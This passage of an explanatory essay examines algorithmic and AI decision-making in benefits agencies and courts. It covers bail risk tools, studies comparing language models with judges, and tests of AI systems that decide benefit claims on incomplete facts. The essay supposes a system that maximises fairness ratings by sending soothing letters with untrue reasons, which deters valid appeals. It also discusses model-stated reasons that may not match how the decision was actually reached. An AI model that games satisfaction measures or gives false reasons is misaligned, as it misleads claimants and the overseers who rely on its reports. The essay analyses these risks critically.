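If people respond to signs of fair treatment, an authority can provide those signs while remaining unfair, a kind of politics the psychologist Craig Haney called "let them eat due process". MacCoun describes a plaintiff who was reluctant to settle because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, took her into an empty courtroom, sat her in the witness chair and listened to her story. She then agreed to settle. An insurance executive also once asked MacCoun how to make meetings with customers more formal so that fewer of them would contest their claims.

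A system trained to maximise perceived fairness could learn to do this without anyone intending it. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and asks them all to rate its fairness from 1 to 7. If it corrected all 100 mistakes, and each of those people changed their rating from 1 to 7, the average would rise by 0.6. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, adding a specific reason to an automated letter raised ratings by 1.2, so the system would gain twice as much from adding reasons to its letters as from eliminating every error. The reasons would not have to be true, since most claimants can't check them, and in the experiment even an empty reference to the regulations raised ratings.

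Placating people can also hide the harm it does. Suppose that 50 of the hundred wrongly refused people would normally appeal and win. If a soothing letter persuades 25 of them not to appeal, 25 more people go without a benefit they are entitled to. The agency's ratings go up and the number of decisions reversed on appeal goes down, so by both measures it seems to have improved.

Defenders of procedural justice research reply that people are not so easy to fool. Lind's students preferred voice that could change the decision, and the German participants preferred specific reasons to empty ones. This is only partly reassuring, because both groups could see the difference, whereas a refused claimant usually can't tell whether anyone considered their statement. Defenders also argue that it is arrogant for researchers to call satisfied people deluded, since people may understand that they lost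 and still be glad that someone heard them out. That is true of many litigants, but it doesn't help the 25 people who would have won their appeals.

MacCoun's more useful answer is that researchers can check whether people's beliefs about a procedure match what it does, without first settling what a just result would be. For example, an agency could ask independent reviewers to decide a random sample of refused claims afresh, without seeing the original decisions or the claimants' satisfaction ratings. If the wrongly refused claimants were as satisfied as the rightly refused ones, the agency would know that it couldn't use the ratings to find its mistakes.

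The agency can also test a machine in a way that is almost impossible with a human official, by having it decide the same file twice, once with the claimant's statement and once without. If the answers never differ, the statements have no effect on the decisions, as with the students who spoke too late. If they differ, the independent reviewers can judge whether the statements improved the decisions. The agency could then use satisfaction ratings to choose between procedures that had passed both tests.

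Whether to keep such checks should not depend on how the people affected rate them. Of the features that Wang and colleagues tested, the independent audit mattered least to job seekers, probably because it gives them nothing they can use individually. A designer who wanted only to please job seekers would therefore drop the audit first.

### A right that doesn't depend on satisfaction

The legal right to be heard doesn't depend on whether a hearing makes anyone feel better. A claimant who was refused without a hearing can challenge the decision even if the courtesy of the refusal delighted them, and hating a proper hearing is not a ground for overturning its result. The law also requires that claimants be heard before the decision is final, a condition that Lind's experiment removed. An official who listens politely only after making a final decision has not given the claimant a fair hearing.

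Some legal rules give people nothing they can use. Wang and colleagues compare EU data protection law, which gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions, with a New York City law on hiring software. The city requires employers to have the software audited for bias and to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but doesn't require them to provide one. The notice might therefore reassure applicants without helping them.

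When courts consider bias, they ask how the decision would look to an informed, fair-minded observer. An agency can't satisfy that observer with a well-written letter, because the observer would also know whether anyone had read the claimant's file.

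## Do algorithms decide better than judges?

Pretrial release is a better test than benefit claims of whether a machine decides better than a person, because court records later show how released defendants behaved, while a benefits agency rarely learns who was entitled. After an arrest in the US, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the law often sets a narrow aim for that decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a city where judges have to release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. The judges may not detain someone for refusing to admit guilt.

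Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between an algorithm predicting misconduct well, predicting it better than judges, and improving the decisions of judges who receive its advice. An algorithm may predict well but still do worse than judges, and even one that predicts better won't improve their decisions if they ignore it.

Existing tools predict clearly better than chance. Whether they beat people depends partly on how researchers set up the comparison. In one well-known experiment, laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but the algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets. The gap was larger when participants weren't told immediately whether each answer was right, as judges rarely are. But the laypeople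 read only a short list of facts, while a judge also sees the defendant and hears the lawyers, so comparing algorithms with real judges' decisions is a better test.

### Missing outcomes and unstated goals

That test is hard to run because a judge's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. If an algorithm would have released a man whom the judge detained, nobody knows whether he would have come back to court. Researchers could assume that he would have behaved like released defendants of the same age with the same charge and criminal record. But this makes the algorithm look safer than it is if the judge detained him because of something missing from the data, such as a threat he made at the hearing.

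Another obstacle is omitted payoffs, which are goals that matter to the judge but don't appear in the data. Suppose a judge releases a single mother with a 40% chance of missing court and detains a man with a 30% chance. A researcher who counts only missed court dates will record a mistake. But the judge may have predicted both risks perfectly and released the mother to keep her with her children. In that case, whether the decision was wrong depends on whether the law allows that aim. A narrow statute reduces this problem, but judges may still care about other goals.

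### The New York simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, addressed both obstacles using the records of more than 750,000 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013. Judges there had to answer a narrow legal question, mainly whether the defendant would return to court. The researchers trained a model on released defendants. It consisted of a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and produced a probability of misconduct for each person.

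To deal with selective labels, they used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. As with the asylum judges, chance largely determined who got which judge. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict one each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 miss court. Of the lenient judge's 900, the algorithm detains the 100 with the highest predicted risk, 50 of whom had missed court. That leaves 800 released defendants, of whom 85 missed court, compared with 110 of the strict judge's 800. These outcomes are all known because the lenient judge had released everyone the algorithm detained.

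The best-known results come from a larger simulation, in which the algorithm decided every case. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% if it detained as many people as the judges did, or cut detention by up to 41.9% if it allowed as much crime as they did. An agency couldn't achieve both reductions in full. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, so the first figure doesn't predict a similar drop in offences such as robbery. As an example of the second, if judges detained 250 of every 1,000 defendants, the algorithm could detain about 145 with the same amount of crime.

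These figures depend on stronger assumptions than the comparison of lenient and strict judges. The algorithm would release some people whom even the most lenient judges detained, so the researchers had to assume how those people would behave. They tried several assumptions about what judges might have seen that isn't in the records. The gains remained when they accounted for the possibility that judges might have been sparing people with jobs or spouses. The figures also depend on courts following the algorithm every time.

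The judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. They were too ready to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to detain low-risk people whose charge was serious. The stricter judges detained extra people from all levels of risk, rather than only the riskiest of the remaining defendants. A model that imitated the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it applied their usual approach without their day-to-day variation.

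The simulated decisions are better by the computer scientist's definition, whichever error one thinks is worse, because they include fewer errors of one kind and no more of the other. They could reduce racial disparities at the same time. A lawyer could still object that a court would struggle to give reasons for a decision based on hundreds of small decision trees, and that nothing a defendant said at the hearing would affect the result.

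### Replacing some decisions or all of them

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) reanalyzed the New York data with fewer assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues had pooled all the judges, which in effect assumed that the judges had the same goals and private information. Rambachan examined judges one at a time and let their goals differ.

This makes it much harder to prove that anyone made a mistake. If a judge may care about any characteristic of a defendant for its own sake, every possible record of decisions is consistent with perfect prediction. The researcher therefore has to say which characteristics a judge might care about directly, such as race, and which matter only as evidence of risk, such as earlier missed court dates. Some records can then be explained only by mistaken predictions. Suppose that, among defendants of the same race, a judge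 releases one group, half of whom miss court, and detains another, of whom at most 30% would have missed court, an upper limit that comes from the comparison with more lenient judges. No attitude to risk explains both decisions, because a judge willing to release the first group should also have been willing to release the second.

At least 20% of the judges failed this test. The others may also have made mistakes that the test couldn't detect. The judges erred mostly on defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. They treated these two groups too much alike, which fits the earlier finding about 75% and 48%.

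Rambachan then simulated handing decisions to an algorithm, and scored the results by a weighted average of missed court dates among released defendants and the share of people detained. Replacing the judges only where they made systematic mistakes, at the extremes of risk, was never worse than leaving all the decisions to them. In a 2022 draft, Rambachan estimated that this improved the score by up to 20% under the least favourable assumptions about missing outcomes. Replacing the judges completely had ambiguous effects, and with some weights it made the score as much as 25% worse, perhaps because judges have useful information about medium-risk defendants that the algorithm lacks.

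Partly replacing judges with an algorithm reduces expected loss for every weight that Rambachan tried, while fully replacing them does so only for some. Anyone who counts a defendant's participation as part of a decision's quality would dislike even partial replacement, because the people with the highest predicted risk, who are the most likely to go to jail, would lose the chance to persuade a judge.

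### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested what judges do with advice, which a simulation can't show. At the first hearing there, a judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying anything. The trial covered cases from June 2017 to December 2019, according to the research organisation MDRC (2023). In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the results of a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses nine factors, mostly about criminal history but including age, to score the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

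In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases. They counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who behaved well. Nobody can observe how people who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but the two halves can still be compared because the random assignment makes them alike.

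Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants, 750 of whom would behave well on a signature bond. Without the PSA, the judge gives a signature bond to 600 of those 750 and unnecessarily demands cash from the other 150. With the PSA, the judge gives one to 580 and unnecessarily demands cash from 170. The researchers can count the 600 and the 580. They don't know the figure of 750, but the difference in unnecessary cash demands is 20 whatever that number is. They can see the opposite error directly, because those defendants got a signature bond and then misbehaved.

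The advice had no significant effect on either kind of error, but it slightly changed what the judge decided. The judge agreed with the tool's recommendations in about 75% of cases after seeing them, up from about 70% without seeing them. That is a small improvement if the goal is for judges to follow a stated rule more often, but it is no improvement by the test of correspondence.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the tool would have done alone. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%. The outcome is unknown where the tool would have been more lenient than the judge, so they could calculate only a range for the difference between the tool's errors and the judge's. The range was fairly narrow because less than a tenth of cases were of this kind. The tool would have demanded cash unnecessarily from clearly more people than the judge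 did, and the difference was especially marked among non-white defendants.

Whether that makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad each error is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if demanding cash unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better if demanding cash unnecessarily is at least 0.35 times as bad as giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a violent crime. Below those ratios, it was unclear from the data which was better, and the tool wasn't clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. The tool would still be more consistent, because a fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

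The language model Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the PSA's inputs. They instructed it to choose cash bail if the risks were "too high", but didn't specify a threshold. The model had to set its own, so the result is little evidence of how well it predicts. Much stronger models have also appeared since.

Ben-Michael and colleagues present these interim results, which cover about 40% of the trial's cases, to illustrate their method. Not all the errors they count are wrongful detentions, because some people pay cash bail and go home.

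### When judges override the advice

The Wisconsin results seem to conflict with those of Angelova and colleagues, who found that most judges would have done better to follow their algorithm. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so a judge who overrides the advice only because of a general preference for leniency does as well as the algorithm, while one who is worse than the algorithm at telling defendants apart has more misconduct among those released. They estimated the missing outcomes by measuring how misconduct changed between stricter and more lenient judges and projecting the trend to a judge who released everyone below a given risk score.

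The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin. The other 10% beat it in both accuracy and fairness, but with only 62 judges in total, that group is about six people.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the successful judges put more on mental health, drug use and financial resources.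 The successful judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Part of the conflict with the Wisconsin trial may come from a difference in method. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so they measure only how well a judge or algorithm picks out the riskier people. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the tool's actual recommendations, which also depend on the threshold the county chose. A tool could rank defendants as well as the judge does and still make more errors because the county set it to recommend cash bail for 36% of them. Only 18% of the defendants in the trial missed court and 25% committed a new crime, so most of the extra people would probably have returned to court and committed no new crime anyway. In that case, the county could change the threshold, which is much easier than fixing a poor ranking. The tools, places and judges also differed,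 so the method may not explain the whole conflict.

If accuracy at a given release rate is what makes bail decisions good, a court should make most judges follow the algorithm and let the best ones depart from it. A lawyer would find this hard to accept, because whether a defendant could get an exception would depend on which judge happened to hear the case.

### Mercy for the young in Virginia

Sentencing is a harder test for algorithms than bail because it has more legitimate goals. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many of the low-risk ones out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the scores, but incarceration did not fall and public safety did not detectably improve.

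In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac first compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to prison. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. They then compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after the change. Low-risk people got shorter sentences and high-risk people got longer ones, so total incarceration stayed about the same. If judges were now imprisoning the riskier people, reoffending should have fallen, but there was no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

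Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they got high scores. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rise would have been 15 points, and young defendants' sentences would have grown by 53% relative to older defendants' sentences.

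Someone who wants sentences to prevent as much crime as possible would call this leniency an error, while someone who wants punishment to match blame would call it a good decision and see strictly following the score as the error. The 2024 simulations show the same conflict, since strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

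Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are also reluctant to jail young people before trial. If so, studies like the New York one may misclassify leniency as bad prediction and exaggerate the gains from using an algorithm. This is a serious objection, but if bail law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, a lawyer would still have to treat leniency towards the young for its own sake as an irrelevant consideration, however humane it is.

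Race is harder to defend as a reason for departing from a score. In Virginia, judges were more lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with black defendants who had the same scores. Racial disparities didn't grow detectably across the state, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* describes a similar finding from New York, where judges ignored recommendations to release defendants more often when the defendant was black.

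### How much advice has changed

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In one laboratory study they cite, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. They find no evidence that judges rely on the tools too much.

Some evidence points to larger effects. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 0.63 times as high after courts adopted a tool. The review calls this reduction small, but if half of all defendants would have gone to jail without the tool, about 39% did with it. The odds of reoffending were 0.85 times as high. Fewer people in jail and less reoffending would be an improvement by almost any definition that looks at results. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Wisconsin trial's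 null result probably deserves more weight, even though it comes from one county.

Advice can also affect judges without giving them new information. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences judges face for their decisions. A recommendation may protect them from blame, as following the prosecution may protect English magistrates.

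Virginia's tool for sex offenders may have worked in the same way. It could only authorise longer sentences for high-risk offenders, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient. The shorter sentences would be an improvement if fear of blame had been making sentences too harsh. They were a failure by the standard of the state's sentencing commission, which had wanted sex offenders to serve longer. A psychologist who tests judgments for accuracy would see no improvement either if the score changed only how safe the judges felt, not how well they predicted.

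Most of this field evidence concerns fairly simple tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA's designers seem to have taken its weights from a standard statistical model and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine learning system in use to assess the risk of crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The New York algorithm also uses advanced machine learning, but its gains were estimated in a simulation in which no judge received its advice.

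## Is a machine that follows the rules more exactly a better judge?

Risk tools only predict how a defendant will behave, but a language model can read the briefs in a lawsuit and write a judgment, so researchers can compare it with judges on questions of law. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have done this twice, using cases that other researchers had given to US federal judges. Both times, the leading models were more formalist than the judges, meaning they came closer to deciding by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences. Posner and Saran leave open whether that made the models better judges.

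### A war crimes appeal

In the first study, *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 judges (later papers count 31) 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They wrote new briefs focused on one easily understood point of law, and each judge saw one of four versions. A weak precedent either supported or opposed the lower court's decision, and the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, which was legally irrelevant.

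The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the lower court differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. With about 16 judges for each defendant, that is a difference of about seven judges, which is still too large to put down to chance. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 91 students from elite US law schools, who, unlike the judges, responded to the law and not to sympathy.

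Posner and Saran (*Judge AI*, 2025) gave the case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Rapoport, a law professor who reviewed the study with a federal judge, notes that the model got the same packet as the judges, containing the facts, the briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. Like the students, GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy. According to Tech.co's *Study*, it followed precedent in over 90% of cases, compared with 85% for the students. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it decide more like the judges, but none worked.

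### A car accident away from home

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, designed the second case and gave it to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes to decide it. A passenger is hurt in a car accident while a friend is giving them a lift, and the judge has to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The choice affects how much the passenger can recover, because only one state caps the damages. The researchers varied three things, which made eight versions:

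- The court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a clear rule, which is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, which is to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.
- The accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- The facts made either the passenger or the driver more sympathetic.

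About 77% of judges followed the Wyoming rule, and fewer than half reached the result that the South Dakota standard seemed to require. Sympathy made no detectable difference this time. Klerman and Spamann add, in their summary in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (published by Lutzi, 2023), that judges in the South Dakota versions tended to apply the law of the place of the accident anyway. They also found some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard.

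In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the case to newer models. Lawtee reports in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Choosing between the two states at random would have given the correct result about 50% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, although some other models did.

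### Did the judges get it wrong?

The simplest explanation is that many judges made mistakes, but some may have deliberately softened a rule they thought gave bad results. In the 2021 version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. The next table shows how two imaginary judges would decide the accident case, one who always applies the law of the place of the accident and one who always avoids the cap.

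| Court and place of accident | Legally correct result | Judge who always uses the place of the accident | Judge who always avoids the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming court, accident in the state with a cap | Cap | Cap | No cap |
| Wyoming court, accident in the state without a cap | No cap | No cap | No cap |
| South Dakota court, accident in the state with a cap | No cap | Cap | No cap |
| South Dakota court, accident in the state without a cap | Cap | No cap | No cap |

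Both judges are right half the time, so we can't tell from the 52% score whether the real judges were careless or generous. Klerman and Spamann found signs of both patterns. Using the place of the accident in South Dakota looks like a plain mistake, since it sometimes leaves the injured person with less money than the law allows. Avoiding the cap may well have been deliberate. But the judges were no more generous to sympathetic passengers, as they should have been if they were adapting the law to the needs of the case. They seem to have disagreed with the legislature about caps in general, and most lawyers would not accept that as a reason for ignoring one.

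Deliberate leniency fits the war crimes appeal better, because sympathy had a large effect there. The leniency is still hard to defend, because the appeal depended on a point of law that was the same for both defendants.

The scoring may also assume formalism. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledge that a judge who applies a standard may be using the discretion it allows. GPT-5's perfect score in the South Dakota versions therefore shows only that it always chose the answer the researchers considered correct. The objection also applies to the war crimes appeal, where a judge could reasonably have given a weak precedent little weight. It doesn't justify the decisions of the nearly one in four judges who didn't follow the rule in the Wyoming versions, because that rule leaves no room for discretion. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*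 finds that few experiments have directly tested how much the law affects judges, and that the effect is "puzzlingly weak".

Some lawyers think formalism is the right standard. Textualists hold that judges should apply the meaning of the enacted words. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) argues that textualists have to welcome machine judges once machines interpret texts better than people do. The paper imagines a new country in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a state-run language model applies them. People could ask the model in advance whether something they planned to do was legal. A textualist could accept that such a model interprets statutes better than people do and still object that nobody could hold it to account.

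The law students are the basis for an argument against formalism. Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* His question implies that experience teaches judges when to depart from the rules. But students are unqualified for many reasons unrelated to how they treat precedent, and they may have been right about this appeal. Experience can also teach bad habits, such as applying a familiar rule in a state that has replaced it.

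A model's formalism also depends on its instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider the parties' sympathetic features made them somewhat less formalist, but still much more rigid than people.

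Formalism gives little guidance where the law leaves a choice, and models can differ enormously in what they choose. For *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus collected 158,388 decisions from five models about whether to break a contract when paying damages would be cheaper than keeping it. Rizner reports that, on identical facts, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breaking the contract 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 recommended it every time. Each model was very consistent, but the advice a client received would have depended almost entirely on which model their lawyer used.

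### Are a model's reasons its real reasons?

Models can write polished judgments, but Posner said in the lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". Models learn law largely from published opinions, in which judges justify their decisions in formal terms. These opinions mostly leave out the sympathies and institutional pressures that also influenced the decisions. A model may therefore have learned to decide cases the way judges say they do.

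This matters to a lawyer because an official may not rely on an irrelevant fact, whether or not the written reasons mention it. Human judges can break this rule too. In the war crimes experiment, the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but none mentioned the defendant's characteristics, which had made a 45-point difference to the results. GPT-4o's decisions depended on the precedent and not on sympathy, so an opinion that cited only the precedent would have explained its decision more accurately than the judges' reasons explained theirs.

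Running the same file twice can show whether a claimant's statement affects a machine's decision, and it can also test the machine's stated reasons. Suppose a system refuses the invented benefit claim because the medical report doesn't show that the claimant has trouble standing. If it still refuses after the agency adds that finding, the reason it gave wasn't decisive. If changing only the claimant's postcode changes the answer, the refusal letter left something out. Researchers can also vary the arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), one model writes the arguments for each side and another assesses how a US, English or Irish court should decide. These tests can expose a false reason, but they can't prove the stated reasons are complete, because nobody can try every change.

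Katz and Zamir's results favour people in one respect, because having to give reasons affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. Perhaps the models' reasons played no part in their answers, or perhaps their answers already matched what formal reasons would suggest. Either way, an agency can't assume that requiring a model to give reasons will make its decisions more careful, as it might with an official.

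### Predicting a ruling and making one

*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that even a model that passed every such test would not be judging. The paper describes an imaginary "syntax monster" that knows the statistical patterns in existing texts well enough to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. Suppose the monster takes over as judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the monster's only true answer is that those were the most likely words, given the other texts. That explains where the ruling came from but gives Tom no reason why he ought to pay.

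Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks any desirable legal system requires judges to decide for reasons that at least try to justify the result. AI systems that learn from data decide from correlations, so they can't meet this requirement, however accurate they become. The standard is deliberately low, and even a judge who applies a rule mechanically meets it, because the existence of a rule is the right sort of reason, even if the rule is bad. On this view, machines could still do work that only requires prediction, such as replacing an economist who forecasts markets.

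The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks it is enough for an AI judge to give persuasive reasons for its decision, even if they don't explain how it got there. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that adding a good argument afterwards wouldn't make a ruling based on the positions of the planets acceptable. In a close case, several results may be defensible, and being produced by a proper process is part of what makes one of them right. Posner takes a similar view of close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

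Critics might answer that human decisions come from brain cells, which don't consider reasons either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says this confuses two levels, because brain cells correspond to a computer's circuits, while conscious reasoning, where people consider reasons, corresponds to the algorithm. But a defender of AI judges can use the same distinction. A model can write out that Wyoming uses the law of the place of the accident, that the accident happened in Kansas, and that Kansas law therefore applies. Calling the underlying process correlation doesn't settle whether those steps amount to following a rule.

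The accident case also counts against the claim that an AI judge merely predicts what human judges would do. A perfect predictor of the 61 judges' decisions would have scored 52%, as the judges did, but GPT-5 scored 100%. Katz and Zamir likewise found that models gave less formalist answers when asked to predict judges' decisions than when asked to decide for themselves. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could reply that GPT-5 was predicting which answer people would *regard* as correct, but many law students do the same in exams, and we don't usually conclude that they can't apply a rule.

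Ebrahimi Afrouzi finds the example of juries harder to answer, since jurors don't explain their verdicts and may reach them for different reasons. One possible reply is that juries decide questions of fact, and that only questions of law need a justifying reason. The argument would then allow a machine to decide the facts.

### Deciding without the facts

Posner and Saran gave every participant in their experiments, human or machine, a complete file. Benefits officials often get incomplete ones, and part of their job is to notice what is missing. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems also notice missing information. They use "presumptuousness" to mean giving a confident answer when the facts don't support one. They note that in 2015 an automated system in Michigan falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud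 without adequate evidence.

Colorado's labour department gave the researchers the material it uses to train its officials. They used this and the state's unemployment law to write 250 questions, most of them about whether someone qualifies for benefits. For instance, a worker who quits after a pay cut may qualify if the cut was unreasonable and the worker objected to it. An official therefore needs to know whether the worker objected and, for example, whether colleagues took the same cut. In 111 questions, the facts were enough for an answer. In the other 139, the researchers left out between one and four critical facts, so the correct answer was "inconclusive".

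They gave four AI systems the relevant law and guidance, first with a basic prompt. They then tested three of the systems with detailed instructions, including one to answer "inconclusive" if critical facts were missing. The table shows how often each system was right.

| System | Complete cases, basic prompt | Incomplete cases, basic prompt | Complete cases, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases, detailed instructions |
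|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | Not tested | Not tested |

With the basic prompt, the systems on average recognised only 15% of the incomplete cases as incomplete. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 94 of the 139, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The basic prompt's request for a "clear determination" may have encouraged the systems to decide. But someone who applied the unemployment law exactly would have seen that the law required more facts, so the systems failed by the formalist's standard. The detailed instructions helped a lot, but they made GPT 5.2 so cautious that it got many more of the complete cases wrong.

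Afane and colleagues did better with SPEC, a system that divides the work among three roles, each performed by a model. The first lists everything the law requires, the second checks each item against the facts, and the third reviews the results and assesses whether any gap could change the outcome. If one could, SPEC answers "inconclusive" and lists what is missing. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was right in 89% of complete cases and the same share of incomplete ones. When the researchers merged the second and third roles, its score on incomplete cases fell to 70%. Real files would probably be harder because they contain vague statements and disputes about which facts matter, whereas the researchers had removed facts cleanly. Newer models may need less help from a system like this.

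Developers could easily miss this problem, because the main legal benchmarks are designed as if every question contained enough facts for an answer. If Afane and colleagues had used only their complete cases, SPEC would have scored 89%, just behind Gemini 3 and NotebookLM at 90%. On all 250 questions, SPEC still scored 89%, while Gemini 3 scored 48% and NotebookLM 44%. A developer who tested GPT 5.2 only on complete cases would also have dropped the detailed instructions, because they cut its score from 85% to 68%.

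An agency wouldn't solve this by using its own closed files as a benchmark. Every closed file ends in a grant or a refusal, so those are the only labels. Suppose a fact is missing and a system estimates a 60% chance that the official eventually granted the claim. Answering "grant" has an expected score of 0.6, while asking for the missing fact scores zero because it matches neither label. Guessing would always score better than asking, however uncertain the system was and however serious a mistake would be. The closed file may also include a letter that an official requested later, in which case the benchmark doesn't test whether the system would have noticed it was missing.

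To reward a system for asking for evidence, the agency would need copies of files from before officials asked for more, with "not yet decidable" as a possible label. It would also need enough complete files to penalise unnecessary requests. A system that answered "inconclusive" to every question in the Colorado test would score 56%, more than any of the four systems scored with the basic prompt.

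## What happens when an agency pursues only what it can measure?

An agency's closed files have no label for "ask for more evidence", so a system trained on them can't learn to ask. Other things that people want from public decisions are also missing from the records, so anyone who builds or manages a decision system has to replace the goal with something the records do contain. An agency can then pursue the replacement so hard that it neglects the goal. This has happened at an American appeals board staffed by human judges and in an Australian debt scheme that relied on a very simple calculation.

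### From a goal to a target

Suppose a legislature wants to support people whose disabilities stop them from earning a living. Its statute turns that goal into a legal test. To train a system, the agency must then turn the test into a target variable, or label. Some of the meaning can be lost when the system's builder chooses a proxy, selects whose records to use, and decides whose errors count.

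With no record of who truly meets the test, the builder might use claimants' earnings over the following two years as a proxy, because the tax office already has them. But a claimant who worked through severe pain to pay the rent would then count as not disabled, and a healthy one who couldn't find a job would count as disabled. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* calls such a proxy a "target of convenience". The chapter adds that better records don't always solve the problem. Even if the police knew about every crime, they might predict crimes accurately without reducing them, because officers sent to a predicted trouble spot may simply see more offences and make more arrests. To reduce crime, the police would need to know what their presence deters, which requires experiments.

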